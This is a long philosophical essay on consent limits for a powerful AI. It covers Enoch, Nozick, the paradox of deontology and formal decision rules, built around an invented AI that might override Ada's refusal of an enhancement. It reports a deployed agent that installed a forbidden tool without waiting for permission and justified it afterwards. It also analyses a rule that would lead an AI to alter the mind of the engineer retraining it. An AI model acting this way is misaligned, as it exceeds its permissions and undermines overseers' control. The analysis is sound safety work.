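In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems important in some cases and worthless in others. He tests each case by asking why actual consent matters there, and then whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. By analogy, hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because it can't quench their thirst.

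Enoch argues that consent serves two purposes, both connected with autonomy. One is nonalienation, by which he means living by commitments that are deeply your own. The other is sovereignty, by which he means having the final say. He doesn't add Feinberg's claim that sovereignty outweighs everything else.

Enoch introduces nonalienation through five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are conscious and refuse, one because she is a Christian Scientist and one because he is afraid of needles. Two more are unconscious but would refuse for the same reasons if awake. The fifth is unconscious and would gladly accept. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three but confident that treating either Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating her needle-fearing counterpart.

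Enoch thinks the difference lies in how deep the refusals go. It can't be that one refusal is more rational, because he stipulates that both would disappear if the patients were fully rational. The Christian Scientist doesn't want the transfusion, and she also wants to be someone whose faith guides her in this way. The man may wish he could get rid of his fear. Overriding her faith attacks something central to who she is, even while she is unconscious. Hypothetical consent can therefore matter, since what patients would say if awake can reveal commitments they cannot express at the time.

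Enoch illustrates sovereignty with an example in which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the health issues and still wants it. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but if she keeps refusing after he insists, she violates his autonomy, because the salt in his dinner is his decision. What he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant, since he has already decided. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but never when the concern is sovereignty.

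Enoch also answers an objection that would make hypothetical consent useless even for nonalienation. If an unconscious patient would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion, and her hypothetical yes adds nothing. Enoch replies that she might accept out of fear of death, love of life, duty to her family or the desire to finish a philosophy paper, and a doctor needs to know only that she would accept, not why. Her hypothetical yes can therefore help justify the transfusion in its own right, and to that extent it matters more than Dworkin's poker example suggests. But Enoch thinks this reply works better for conditions such as "if she were informed" than for "if she were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already amount to asking what there is good reason to accept. An AI that idealizes people's thinking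 as well as their knowledge is therefore more open to the objection.

People who have never read philosophy seem to treat consent more as a matter of sovereignty. A talk abstract, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, describes studies in which ordinary people considered consent valid as long as the person was able to decide, even if the decision itself was neither rational nor authentic. This supports Ada only modestly, because the studies concern people who said yes, and a common belief about consent could be wrong.

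What Ada's refusal protects depends on why she refuses. If she values her memory as it is and wants to go on valuing it, both nonalienation and sovereignty count against the enhancement. If she is afraid of brain procedures and wishes she weren't, nonalienation may favour the enhancement while sovereignty still counts against it. The AI cannot infer from its 95% figure which description fits, because the figure concerns what Ada would choose if she were better informed, not what she would choose if she acted on her deepest commitments. Enoch's example of a weak-willed Christian Scientist shows how the two choices can differ. If awake, the man would beg for blood because he fears death, against a faith he still holds. Enoch says he is unsure what the doctors should do if the man is unconscious.

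### Where a predicted yes seems to be enough

The unconscious patient is the clearest case for acting on a prediction, and Dworkin himself treats it as an exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that he would consent helps to justify a transfusion, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin argues that the man was already disposed to consent at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked. Anyone who thinks that only actual consent can matter has to explain why the doctor shouldn't let him bleed to death. But the doctor relies on a prediction because the man can't answer, whereas Ada has already answered.

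Enoch's bridge case, which he adapts from Mill, is harder because the person objects. A walker is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. You don't share a language, and the interpreter will arrive too late. Enoch suggests that you may hold the walker back, since they would change their plans if they knew. Most people would agree, and the example shows that a present "no" isn't always decisive. But you hold the walker back only until you can explain, and then they can decide whether to cross. The AI can already explain things to Ada, and she would not get the decision back after a lasting enhancement.

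Fred's friend, who gives him box B when he asked for A, also seems to do nothing wrong. In a similar case from Enoch, a composer appears to have made a mistake in a score. Correcting it may respect her authority over her own music, because she presumably didn't mean to write the wrong note. If she is there insisting that it is not a mistake, you might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical commitments, but you could not claim to be respecting her authority. Likewise, handing over B corrects Fred's mistake about where the diamond is, but if he hears where it is and still wants A, then even under Yudkowsky's rule for human beings he may have it.

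The hardest refusals for a defender of consent are those that defeat the refuser's own aims. Suppose Ada has spent twenty years on a history of her town and can no longer keep track of her sources. She refuses the enhancement only because she once read, wrongly, that it erases childhood memories. She is tired of the subject and won't discuss it. If the AI respects her refusal, she may never finish the book, and by the standard of nonalienation, the consent limit has made her life less her own. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the view that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious, and a refusal like Ada's deserves some suspicion too.

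Feinberg would answer that Ada has the right to make mistakes with her own life, but this is easier to accept about a seat belt than about twenty years' work. A defender can add that an AI with permission to override self-defeating refusals would have to decide which of Ada's aims mattered most. She wants to finish the book, but she also wants people to stop bringing up the procedure, and the AI would be ranking one above the other on her behalf. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't lessen the loss of the book. Someone who cares mainly about nonalienation could reasonably think that loss too great to accept.

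### Obeying a person or inferring what they want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives an early theoretical result on the reason from error. It considers a person who is not perfectly rational, and whose orders to a robot therefore sometimes fail to match their underlying preferences. One kind of robot follows each order literally, while another tries to infer the person's preferences and acts on those. The paper shows that the second kind can always do better for the person, so there is a trade-off between how obedient a robot is and how much good it can do its owner.

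The case for relying on inference is weaker when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues analyse how performance degrades when a robot is mistaken about which features of a situation the person cares about, or about how rational the person is. They also examine how a robot could start to detect such mistakes. They suggest a middle course, in which robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

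A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a mistake about rationality can matter. Suppose the AI assumes that people's answers match their informed preferences 80% of the time. A refusal is then four times as likely from someone who would reject the enhancement when informed as from someone who would accept it, so it divides the odds of an informed yes by four. If the AI is still 95% confident after Ada refuses that she would accept when informed (odds of 19 to 1), it must have started at 76 to 1. But if Ada's answers actually match her informed preferences 99% of the time, her refusal should have divided the odds by 99, leaving 76 to 99, or a probability of about 43%. With a correct view of her reliability, the AI would have concluded that she probably wouldn't accept.

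A feature missing from the AI's model can be harder to notice. Perhaps Ada values forgetting because it helped her through a bereavement, but the model includes only the usefulness of memory and the risks of the procedure. Collecting more data about usefulness and risk would make the AI more confident without making it more accurate. Her refusal might be the AI's only evidence of what its model leaves out.

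Milli and colleagues judge a robot by the value it attains for its owner, so their comparison does not address whether Ada has a right to decide. The same is true of *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which analyzes when a robot would let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines are safer when designed with some uncertainty about their objectives. But an AI that deferred to Ada only because it was uncertain would have less reason to defer as it learned more.

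A more recent experiment, reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), gives some support to inference. People made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing their preferences. One AI agent received the choices and another received the prompt. About half the people conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better through the prompt, and for the remaining quarter there was no difference. An AI can therefore learn more from what people do than from what they say, at least when they are choosing between lotteries. But a refusal of a particular procedure is much harder to misread than a vague description of a taste for risk.

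Other researchers ask when a machine should override an instruction. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes an AI teammate that keeps track of standing goals, interprets what its handler wants at the moment, infers how the handler plans to get it, and checks whether the plan fits the goals. If it finds a conflict, it decides how to respond. If its model of the handler is wrong, it could err at nearly every step. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) would let the user override the machine's objection through a chain of command, so that a person's actual decision is final. Its examples include a robot guide dog that won't set off when it isn't safe, and an assistant that won't bring beer to an alcoholic. These machines refuse to do something for a person, which is less intrusive than doing something to a person who has said no.

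*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case closer to Ada's. An AI agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. After receiving forwarded content that made the general instruction more prominent, it asked for permission to install the tool, but went ahead without waiting for an answer. In a debrief, it wrote that the benefits were so high that "it surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". An AI that treated a large enough expected benefit as a substitute for permission would reason this way. This was a single incident, the instructions really did conflict, and the agent's later explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. Still, it shows that a deployed system can produce this kind of justification after acting without permission.

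### If the AI were certain about Ada

Under pure extrapolation, the AI accepts more harm for the same benefit as its confidence rises. At 95% confidence it accepts harm up to 19 times the benefit, and at 99%, up to 99 times. At 100% it ignores the harm altogether, because it sees no chance of being wrong. If that certainty is justified, the possibility of error is no longer a reason to require actual consent.

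A designer cannot assume that an AI's certainty about what Ada would agree to is justified, because an AI with a bad model of her might be just as certain as one with a good model. The designer therefore still has a reason to protect her from the AI's mistakes. That reason would weaken if years of testing showed that the AI's predictions about people like her were correct.

Suppose everyone knows the AI is right that she would agree if she understood the facts. If the facts would persuade her, the AI can tell her them, and overriding her refusal would only save time. Overriding her does more than that only if she won't listen, or listens without understanding. But then the AI would be operating on a woman who still refuses, because of what she would say if she had understood.

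The AI would also need to be certain about the override itself, which its prediction about the enhancement doesn't cover. Enoch makes a similar point about sex. An ideal adviser who wants what is best for you would very plausibly not want you to have sex when you have not actually consented. Enoch isn't sure that the adviser would say the same about other intrusions on the body.

If the AI were certain that the better-informed Ada would approve of the override too, and that her refusal didn't express any deep commitment, nonalienation would no longer count against the enhancement. The only remaining objection would be that the decision is hers and she has said no. Feinberg thinks that is enough. Enoch agrees that it counts but doesn't say how much, and he thinks some decisions about the body matter more for sovereignty than others. Ada's case is stronger than his patients' in one way, since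 she is healthy and loses only a benefit by refusing.

Enoch also leaves open whether sovereignty matters in its own right, or only because people who have the final say usually live by their own commitments. If it matters only for that reason, Ada has no remaining complaint against the AI, because the override would serve her commitments better than her refusal does. If it matters in its own right, a hundred people in her position would each have a complaint, even if all of them would have accepted and none was worse off.

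## Choosing the form of the limit: side constraint, lexical priority or weight

A designer who accepts that Ada's refusal counts in its own right must still decide how the AI should take it into account when choosing what to do. The refusal could be a weight against the enhancement that a large enough benefit can override, a question the AI settles before it considers benefits, or a constraint that removes the enhancement from the AI's options. If Ada is the only person involved and the weight is large, the AI leaves her alone under all three. The three forms give different results when other people can also violate consent, or when the AI has already begun to violate it.

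### Nozick on rights as limits on action

The idea of taking actions off the list comes from the third chapter of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which describes rights as side constraints on what people may do. Essential Scholars (2022) explains the term by comparing moral constraints with physical ones. Physics makes it impossible to be in two places at once, while a moral constraint rules out things a person could do, because doing them would be wrong. A consent limit is a moral constraint, since the AI could enhance Ada but the limit forbids it.

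Nozick contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* explains as the aim of minimising total rights violations, weighted by seriousness. Someone with that aim might have to violate a right. In an example from teaching notes at Pomona College, a sheriff can execute one innocent person to save ten others from dying in a riot. He should do so if his goal is to save as many innocent lives as possible, but he may not if the innocent person's right is a side constraint, even though the ten will die.

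The notes also discuss why the sheriff doesn't face a dilemma, even though "never kill the innocent" and "protect the innocent from being killed" seem to require opposite things. Nozick avoids the dilemma by making the basic rights negative. They forbid people to do certain things to others, so anyone can respect all of them at once by not doing those things. A designer who added a duty to protect people from modification, with the same standing as the ban on modifying them, would recreate the dilemma.

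Nozick bases side constraints on the fact that people are separate from one another. Each of us accepts some sacrifices for our own greater good, as when we go to the dentist. He argues that society can't justify harming some people for the greater good of others in the same way, because no larger being both suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," he writes in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes at length. The person who is harmed gets nothing in return and has no other life.

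According to the encyclopedia, this argument is too quick, because a utilitarian need not believe in any larger being. A utilitarian can say that it is rational to reduce costs wherever they fall, and that going to the dentist is a case where they all fall on one person. To resist this, Nozick must insist that a cost to me makes sense only for the sake of a benefit to me, at least until someone gives a further argument. Even then, it follows only that I need not sacrifice myself for others. It is a separate claim that others wrong me if they force the sacrifice on me, and the encyclopedia notes that Nozick asserts it without recognising that it is separate.

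Ada's case exposes a more direct gap, because the AI aims to enhance her for her own good, not to sacrifice her for someone else. The costs and benefits both fall within her life, so the separateness of persons gives no reason against adding them up. Nozick conceded that a principle against sacrificing one person to benefit another does not by itself forbid paternalism. A right that protects Ada has to protect her choices even when they leave her worse off. To justify such a right, a defender needs something like Feinberg's claim that her life is hers to decide about.

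The same gap appears in Nozick's fourth chapter, where he considers letting people cross one another's boundaries without consent as long as they pay compensation. Legal theorists call this protecting a claim by a liability rule. Under a property rule, others need the owner's agreement, however much they offer. If only a liability rule protected Ada's claim to her own brain, the AI would owe her nothing for a successful enhancement, because she would have no loss to compensate. A consent limit therefore has to work like a property rule. Nozick admits that allowing compensated crossings "embodies the use of persons as means".

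### From some constraint to absolute constraint

Most people agree that the sheriff must not hang one innocent person to save ten, but that does not commit them to the same answer if the riot would kill ten million. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, finds an "illicit slide" of this kind in Nozick's chapter, from "some" to "all", or from "to some extent" to "entirely". He greatly admires Nozick's description of side constraints, but thinks the features of ordinary morality that Nozick appeals to support only a moderate view. Bader and Meadowcroft, summarizing his argument in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick’s Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describe that view as a hybrid of goals and constraints, with principles for weighing one against the other.

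Arneson also objects that absolute constraints amount to complete self-ownership, which would rule out any enforceable duty to help others. *Arneson vs. Nozick on Libertarian Rights*, a blog post by Natural Rights Libertarian, replies that Arneson wrongly makes Nozick's view depend on self-ownership, and the Stanford Encyclopedia likewise finds no mention of self-ownership in the part of Nozick's book that introduces side constraints. They may well be right, but this reply doesn't justify the step from "some" to "all". The objection about helping others matters less for a limit that covers only changes to body and mind, because such a limit could coexist with high taxes and a legal duty to rescue strangers.

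Nozick wasn't consistently an absolutist. He left open whether side constraints give way to avert a moral catastrophe, and *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that he implicitly relies on a restricted conception of natural rights. Notes from Pomona College point out that people recognise many exceptions to the rights they believe in, and suggest there may be an alternative to treating rights as either goals or side constraints.

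It helps a designer to separate the form of a limit from its strength. A side constraint can have an exception for enormous stakes and still differ from a weight. Below the threshold for the exception, the benefits of modifying someone who refuses don't count in favour of doing so, whereas under a weight they always count. Arneson's argument is therefore a reason to consider an exception, but it doesn't show that the AI should weigh every refusal against the benefits of overriding it.

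### Four rules and a hundred people

The options are easier to compare as formulas. For each action *a* available to the AI, *U*(*a*) is the action's value according to people's extrapolated preferences. *V*(*a*) is the number of violations, by anyone, that would follow if the AI took the action, and *S*(*a*) is the number of those that the AI itself would commit, now or later.

- *Weighted penalty.* The AI chooses the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λ*V*(*a*), where λ is the price of one violation.
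- *Fewest violations by anyone.* The AI finds the actions with the lowest *V*(*a*), and chooses the one with the highest *U*(*a*) among them. This is lexical priority for minimising everyone's violations.
- *Fewest violations by the AI.* The AI does the same with *S*(*a*), so it gives lexical priority to minimising its own violations.
- *Side constraint.* The AI discards every action that would itself modify someone without consent. It then chooses the action with the highest *U*(*a*) from those that remain.

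Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can offer the memory enhancement to 100 people. Sixty accept and 40 refuse. Each enhancement is worth 10 by extrapolated preference, whether or not the person has agreed, so enhancing everyone is worth 1,000 and enhancing only those who accept is worth 600. Nobody else is violating anyone's consent.

Three of the rules lead the AI to enhance only the sixty. That plan involves no violations, so it has the lowest possible count under either lexical rule, and a side constraint removes every plan that includes a refuser. Under the weighted penalty, enhancing everyone scores 1,000 − 40λ, which is less than the 600 from enhancing just the sixty only if λ is above 10. The AI therefore enhances everyone if λ is 9, since that plan scores 640, but leaves the refusers alone if λ is 12, since the score would fall to 520.

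The number of refusers makes no difference here, because the AI compares 10 with λ for each of them separately. A penalty of 12 would protect any number of refusers if each had 10 to gain, but none if the enhancement became worth 13 to each. If five of them had 50 to gain and the rest had 10, the AI would override only those five, the people it expects to help most.

A designer could respond by setting λ higher than any benefit the AI might find. If no violation could ever gain more than 50 in total, a penalty of 51 would protect the forty refusers as well as a ban does. But modifying one person may also benefit others. If one refuser's improved memory would bring a gain of 1 to each of eight billion people, the penalty would need to exceed eight billion. A designer who is confident about the upper bound can make a weight work like a ban, but if that estimate is too low, the AI may still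 override a refusal.

A weight has the advantage that it can vary with the seriousness of the change, whereas the lexical rules as stated only count violations. An AI that minimised the number of violations by anyone would erase one person's personality to stop two others from being given a mild stimulant without their agreement. A designer can fix this by having the AI minimise a total weighted by severity. That reintroduces some weighing, but only of violations against other violations, and benefits still cannot justify a violation.

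Giving strict priority to minimising violations by anyone has another problem. In any large population somebody is always violating somebody's consent, so the AI could spend all its time on prevention. If it could prevent one extra violation on another continent by abandoning the sixty willing people, it would have to abandon them. It would also have reason to watch everyone closely, since surveillance doesn't modify anybody. The two rules about the AI's own conduct don't require it to prevent other people's violations.

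### Where the rules part

In a variant of this case, a rival with the same technology will modify five people who have refused unless the AI modifies a sixth, who has also refused. Each modification is again worth 10. Under the rule that minimises everyone's violations, the AI should modify the sixth person, because one violation is fewer than five. The rule that minimises the AI's own violations and the side constraint both forbid this.

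Under the weighted penalty, modifying the sixth person scores 10 − λ and holding back scores 50 − 5λ, so modifying scores higher whenever λ is above 10. Any penalty large enough to stop the AI from modifying the forty refusers for their own good therefore also makes it modify someone at the rival's request. A designer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to the AI's own violations. If λ is 12, holding back then scores 50 and modifying scores −2.

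The practical objection to having an AI count everyone's violations, not only its own, is that it opens the AI to blackmail. Anyone who wants a particular person modified need only threaten to modify two others. An AI under a side constraint would not comply, so the blackmailer has nothing to gain by making the threat. This argument doesn't apply when the danger isn't a threat. Suppose a faulty machine is about to modify five people and the AI can stop it only by modifying a sixth. The side constraint then results in four more violations. But it still lets the AI warn the five, lock the door or cut the power, since none of those modifies anyone, so the AI will seldom face such a choice.

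The rule that minimises the AI's own violations conflicts with the side constraint when the AI predicts its own future conduct. Suppose an engineer is about to retrain the AI, and the AI foresees that it will modify five refusers afterwards. It could prevent this by altering the engineer's mind today, against her will. It would then commit one violation over its whole existence instead of five, so the minimising rule requires it to alter her mind. A side constraint forbids the act regardless of what it would prevent. The minimising rule is seriously defective because it gives the AI a reason to tamper with the people who oversee it, even if the AI is mistaken about their plans.

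The side constraint has trouble in a different situation, where every option contains a violation. Suppose a clerical error has led the AI to begin treating three people who had refused, and the equipment lets it stop either two of the treatments or none. It will complete at least one, so the side constraint permits neither option. Under both lexical rules, the AI should stop two. The same is true with a penalty of 12, under which stopping two scores −2 and letting all three finish scores −6.

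If the rule's fallback is to do nothing, all three treatments run to the end, which is the worst result for the refusers. If the rule forbids only starting a modification, it permits both options, and the AI lets all three treatments finish because that scores 30 by extrapolated preference rather than 10. The obvious repair is a backup rule that the AI must minimize violations when it cannot avoid committing one. The backup should apply only in that situation, or it will bring back the problem with the engineer.

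| Rule | Hundred people | Rival's threat | Retraining | Three mistaken treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 12 on everyone's violations | Enhances the 60 | Modifies the sixth person | Alters the engineer | Stops two |
| Fewest violations by anyone | Enhances the 60 | Modifies the sixth person | Alters the engineer | Stops two |
| Fewest violations by the AI | Enhances the 60 | Holds back | Alters the engineer | Stops two |
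| Side constraint | Enhances the 60 | Holds back | Holds back | No permitted action |

### The paradox of deontology

The rival's threat is an instance of an old puzzle. Few people find it strange that a constraint should block a gain in happiness. Michael Otsuka's chapter *Are deontological constraints irrational?* gives the example of conscripting a worker to certain death to repair a fault in a live World Cup broadcast that a billion people are enjoying. Any constraint against killing rules this out. But in the rival's case, breaking the constraint would reduce the very thing it forbids. If it is so bad to modify people against their will, how can it be rational to forbid the act that would leave fewer people modified in this way?

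Samuel Scheffler pressed this question, which philosophers call the paradox of deontology, in the 1980s. Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. In a thesis on the paradox, Bruns (2021) notes that constraints against such acts match widely shared moral intuitions, which makes them hard to give up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies for Nozick that the puzzle depends on assuming both that an act is wrong because its consequences are bad and that the badness of several such acts adds up across people. Nozick rejects both assumptions, so he doesn't contradict himself. But anyone who doesn't already share his view will still want to know why a refusal should limit what the AI does without also giving it a reason to prevent violations by others.

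One answer is to give every agent its own goal. The AI aims to commit no violations itself, and the rival ought to have the same aim for himself. According to Bader and Meadowcroft's summary, Otsuka thinks this version faces straightforward counterexamples. The AI that alters the engineer to prevent its own later violations seems to be one. The goal could instead concern only what the AI does now, but Otsuka finds that implausible and unmotivated because it depends on morally arbitrary distinctions, such as whether a violation would happen today or later.

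This is a good objection to a theory of what agents should care about, but it is less damaging to a design. A designer can make an AI judge only its present action without believing that people who refuse today matter more than people who refuse tomorrow. The designer might do this because the AI's forecasts of its own future conduct are unreliable, or because an intruder could fake the evidence for them.

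Frances Kamm defends constraints by appealing to people's status rather than to what happens to them. If it were permissible to modify one refuser to spare five, all six would be people whom others may modify whenever doing so would spare a greater number. If it is impermissible, all six are inviolable to that extent, even the five whom the rival modifies, because he wrongs them. The constraint expresses this status, which everyone already has, rather than aiming to produce as much inviolability as possible.

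Otsuka prefers this kind of explanation to one that relies on goals, but he raises a difficulty about what he calls saveability. The more inviolable people are, the fewer things anyone may do to save them. The five could complain that the sixth person's status leaves them at the rival's mercy, and say they would gladly accept a slightly lower status to be rescued. Kamm's account explains what a constraint would express, but a critic can still ask why inviolability gives people a higher status than saveability does.

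In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), Eric Mack starts from a claim that Scheffler himself accepts, that people have a personal prerogative not to sacrifice themselves for the best overall outcome. Mack argues that this prerogative supports restrictions on everyone else, who may not suppress a person's exercise of it even if that would serve the overall good. It would be odd to tell Ada that she is free to keep the memory she has but that the AI is equally free to change it, because a prerogative that others may override whenever it is inconvenient offers her very little.

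Mack's argument works well against overriding people for the general good. It works less well against the rival, because the five have prerogatives too, and someone who cares about people's freedom to refuse might want to protect as many refusals as possible. Mack has to reply that a prerogative requires restraint from each agent who deals with its holder, which is different from requiring agents to maximize unsuppressed refusal. Kamm and Mack therefore rely on much the same idea, that respecting something differs from promoting it.

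Sen thinks side constraints are too rigid. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), he proposes "goal rights", whose fulfilment and violation count in evaluating outcomes. In his main example, Donna can save her friend Ali from a racist beating only by breaking into Charles's room to find out where Ali is. A strict side constraint protecting Charles's privacy would forbid this, but most people would think she should do it. The example counts against constraints that cover too much, though. Entering a room doesn't modify anyone's body or mind, so a consent limit of the kind at issue here would let an AI do what Donna does.

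Sen also allows the evaluation to depend on who is acting, so an agent may count its own violations as worse than other people's. In the rival's case, this could mean a penalty of 12 on every violation and an extra 20 on the AI's own. Modifying the sixth person then scores 10 − 12 − 20 = −22, and holding back scores −2 for each person the rival threatens. The AI holds back if he threatens ten people but gives in if he threatens twelve. Sen's approach appeals to anyone who thinks numbers must matter eventually, but the designer has to choose the extra weight, and a blackmailer who learns it can work out how many people to threaten.

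Christa Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* considers a version of the paradox in which all the violations fall on one person. Suppose Ada has refused six procedures, and the rival will carry out five of them unless the AI carries out the remaining one. The separateness of persons gives no objection to modifying her, since the AI would not be using Ada for anyone else's sake. If the AI refrains, no other person can complain that it has put Ada's status above their rescue. Many people who would protect the sixth refuser from the rival's bargain will feel much less sure about protecting Ada.

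If Ada can speak for herself, the AI can ask her. She may agree to the one procedure to escape the rival's five, and then the AI does not violate her consent, as long as agreement under the rival's threat counts. She may also refuse and risk the rival's five. In that case the AI should go ahead anyway if the purpose of the limit is to keep violations out of her life, but should accept her answer if the limit gives her the final say. The one-life case therefore suggests that a side constraint on behalf of refusers rests more on sovereignty than on Nozick's point about separate lives.

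### How AI research writes these rules

Researchers have already formalized most of these rules mathematically. They usually start with the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy specifies an action for each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers the version that adds costs. The agent still maximises its expected reward, but only among policies whose expected total cost stays within a fixed budget. If each violation costs 1 and the budget is 0, the AI in the hundred-person example enhances only the willing sixty. If the budget is 5, it also modifies five refusers, for a total reward of 650. Setting the budget is a moral choice as much as a technical one, and a positive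 budget lets the AI choose whose refusals to ignore.

A common way to solve such problems is to turn the budget back into a penalty and raise the penalty until the budget holds. In the example, any penalty above 10 is enough. Unlike with a weighted penalty, the designer sets the number of violations allowed, and the computation finds the penalty that enforces it. If the enhancement becomes worth 13, the penalty rises too, and the forty refusers remain protected.

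Other researchers encode lexical priority directly. In 2015 Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published a method for decision processes with several reward functions in a fixed order of importance. The agent first finds the policies that do best on the most important reward, then chooses among those the ones that do best on the next. The designer can add slack, which is the amount of the first reward that the agent may give up to do better on the second. If minimizing violations came first and the slack were five, the AI would again modify five refusers for 650. In 2022 Skalse, Hammond and colleagues published algorithms for agents that learn by trial and error to pursue such ranked objectives.

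A learning system with lexical priority needs some slack, even though slack may seem to defeat the purpose of the priority. Under strict priority, the second reward matters only when policies tie exactly on the first, and noisy estimates almost never tie. The AI would then choose between policies based on tiny and possibly illusory differences in expected violations, and ignore the benefits to the sixty willing people. A side constraint does not need ties because it depends only on whether an action is permitted, though it raises other problems when the AI is unsure about that.

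In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. One of his examples is an AI that would replace humanity with a larger number of happier beings. No finite penalty reliably rules this out, because the promised value can always be larger. He also argues that a system with absolute constraints would not maximise expected value, but need not behave irrationally or come under pressure to become a maximiser. A ban on modifying refusers could take this form. Barrington's argument concerns what constraints can do in principle, and training a system to have one is a separate problem.

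### Two documents from 2026

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) apply the same structure to present-day assistants. They want developers to stop aligning AI with aggregated human preferences. An AI should instead pursue competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These constraints "bound the feasible region", so the AI may not violate them to solve the problem better. If no option satisfies them all, it refuses.

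Kazeev and Phan's argument for making honesty a constraint also applies to consent. An AI that developers grade by outcomes will discover that some lies help people. For example, overstating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it, and exaggerated encouragement gets a runner through training. Kazeev and Phan point out that outcomes alone cannot distinguish an honest answer from a beneficial lie, so a system that learns only from outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Similarly, if an enhancement works equally well with or without Ada's agreement, an AI scored only on the result has no reason to ask her.

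They also apply the constraints to CEV. If extrapolated humanity approved of some benevolent deception, an AI following CEV would deceive, but theirs would not. They describe their proposal as, in part, a refusal to let "even extrapolated wanting override the constraints". The hybrid design has the same central idea, with consent as the constraint instead of honesty. They are less strict in practice, conceding that absolute honesty is utopian for a product that people must want to use and settling for a standard above that of the surrounding society. Under that standard, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial.

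Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more explicit about the form of its hard constraints, which limit only what Claude itself does. It treats them as filters on the actions Claude may consider, so Claude does not weigh them against other considerations. In a version of the retraining case, it tells Claude to keep to a constraint now even if doing so means that someone will predictably retrain Claude to break one later. The hard constraints are therefore side constraints on the present act, and don't require Claude to minimise violations, whether by everyone or by itself over time.

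Neither document contains a consent rule. An AI would not break Kazeev and Phan's honesty constraint if it truthfully told Ada that it was about to enhance her against her will. Their lawfulness constraint would often stop it, since operating on an unwilling adult is normally a crime, but Ada would lose that protection if the law allowed the operation.

Both documents also rely on refusal as a safe option. Anthropic reasons that Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint at once by declining to act, and Kazeev and Phan say that declining a request satisfies all of theirs. This is reasonable for a system that mostly answers requests, but if an AI is partway through treating three people who never agreed to it, declining to act means letting the equipment run. A designer who borrows the form of the limit from either document would still need a rule for that situation.

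## Defining what the limit covers and what counts as consent

Ada's refusal of the memory enhancement is an easy case because the procedure would clearly change her brain and she has said no. Much of what a powerful AI might do would change people less obviously, and many of those people would have said nothing. A designer therefore has to specify which changes need consent and what the AI should accept as consent.

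### Why body and mind

A consent limit could protect many things about a person. Cederborg's rule, for example, applies to any preference that refers to someone. The core is usually narrower and centers on the body, partly because the law already requires consent there. In English law, touching someone without consent can be a crime or a civil wrong. Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity".

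Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, argue that this protection doesn't depend on injury. In their example, an intruder enters your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a little sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. He has still wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only entered the room. This matters for an AI whose interventions would mostly be beneficial, because a rule against injuring people would not prevent those interventions.

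The law protects minds less thoroughly than bodies. Douglas and Forsberg discuss the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who find it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. Bublitz and Merkel propose a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation. Their examples include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite enhancer and an online store that uses subliminal images.

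Douglas and Forsberg add two cases about a well-meaning barista. In one, she slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks sad. In the other, she slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who seems wheezy. The two drugs intrude on the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a different way, plausibly because it also interferes with the customer's mind.

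Douglas and Forsberg think Bublitz and Merkel infer too quickly that people have a right against invasion of their minds from the claim that states have a duty not to invade them. States might have that duty only because they usually do more harm than good when they interfere, and this reason would weaken as an AI became more reliable. They don't claim to have settled whether the law should recognise the right.

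In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a broader right to modify oneself as one wishes. He argues that people can't live freely if others control their bodies, and that the right extends to the brain because thinking depends on it. On his view, nobody may force Ada to change or prevent her from changing, though nobody has to help her. A consent limit only prohibits forcing her to change. An AI that stopped Ada from buying the enhancement elsewhere would still comply, so a designer who agrees with Sandberg also needs a rule against obstruction.

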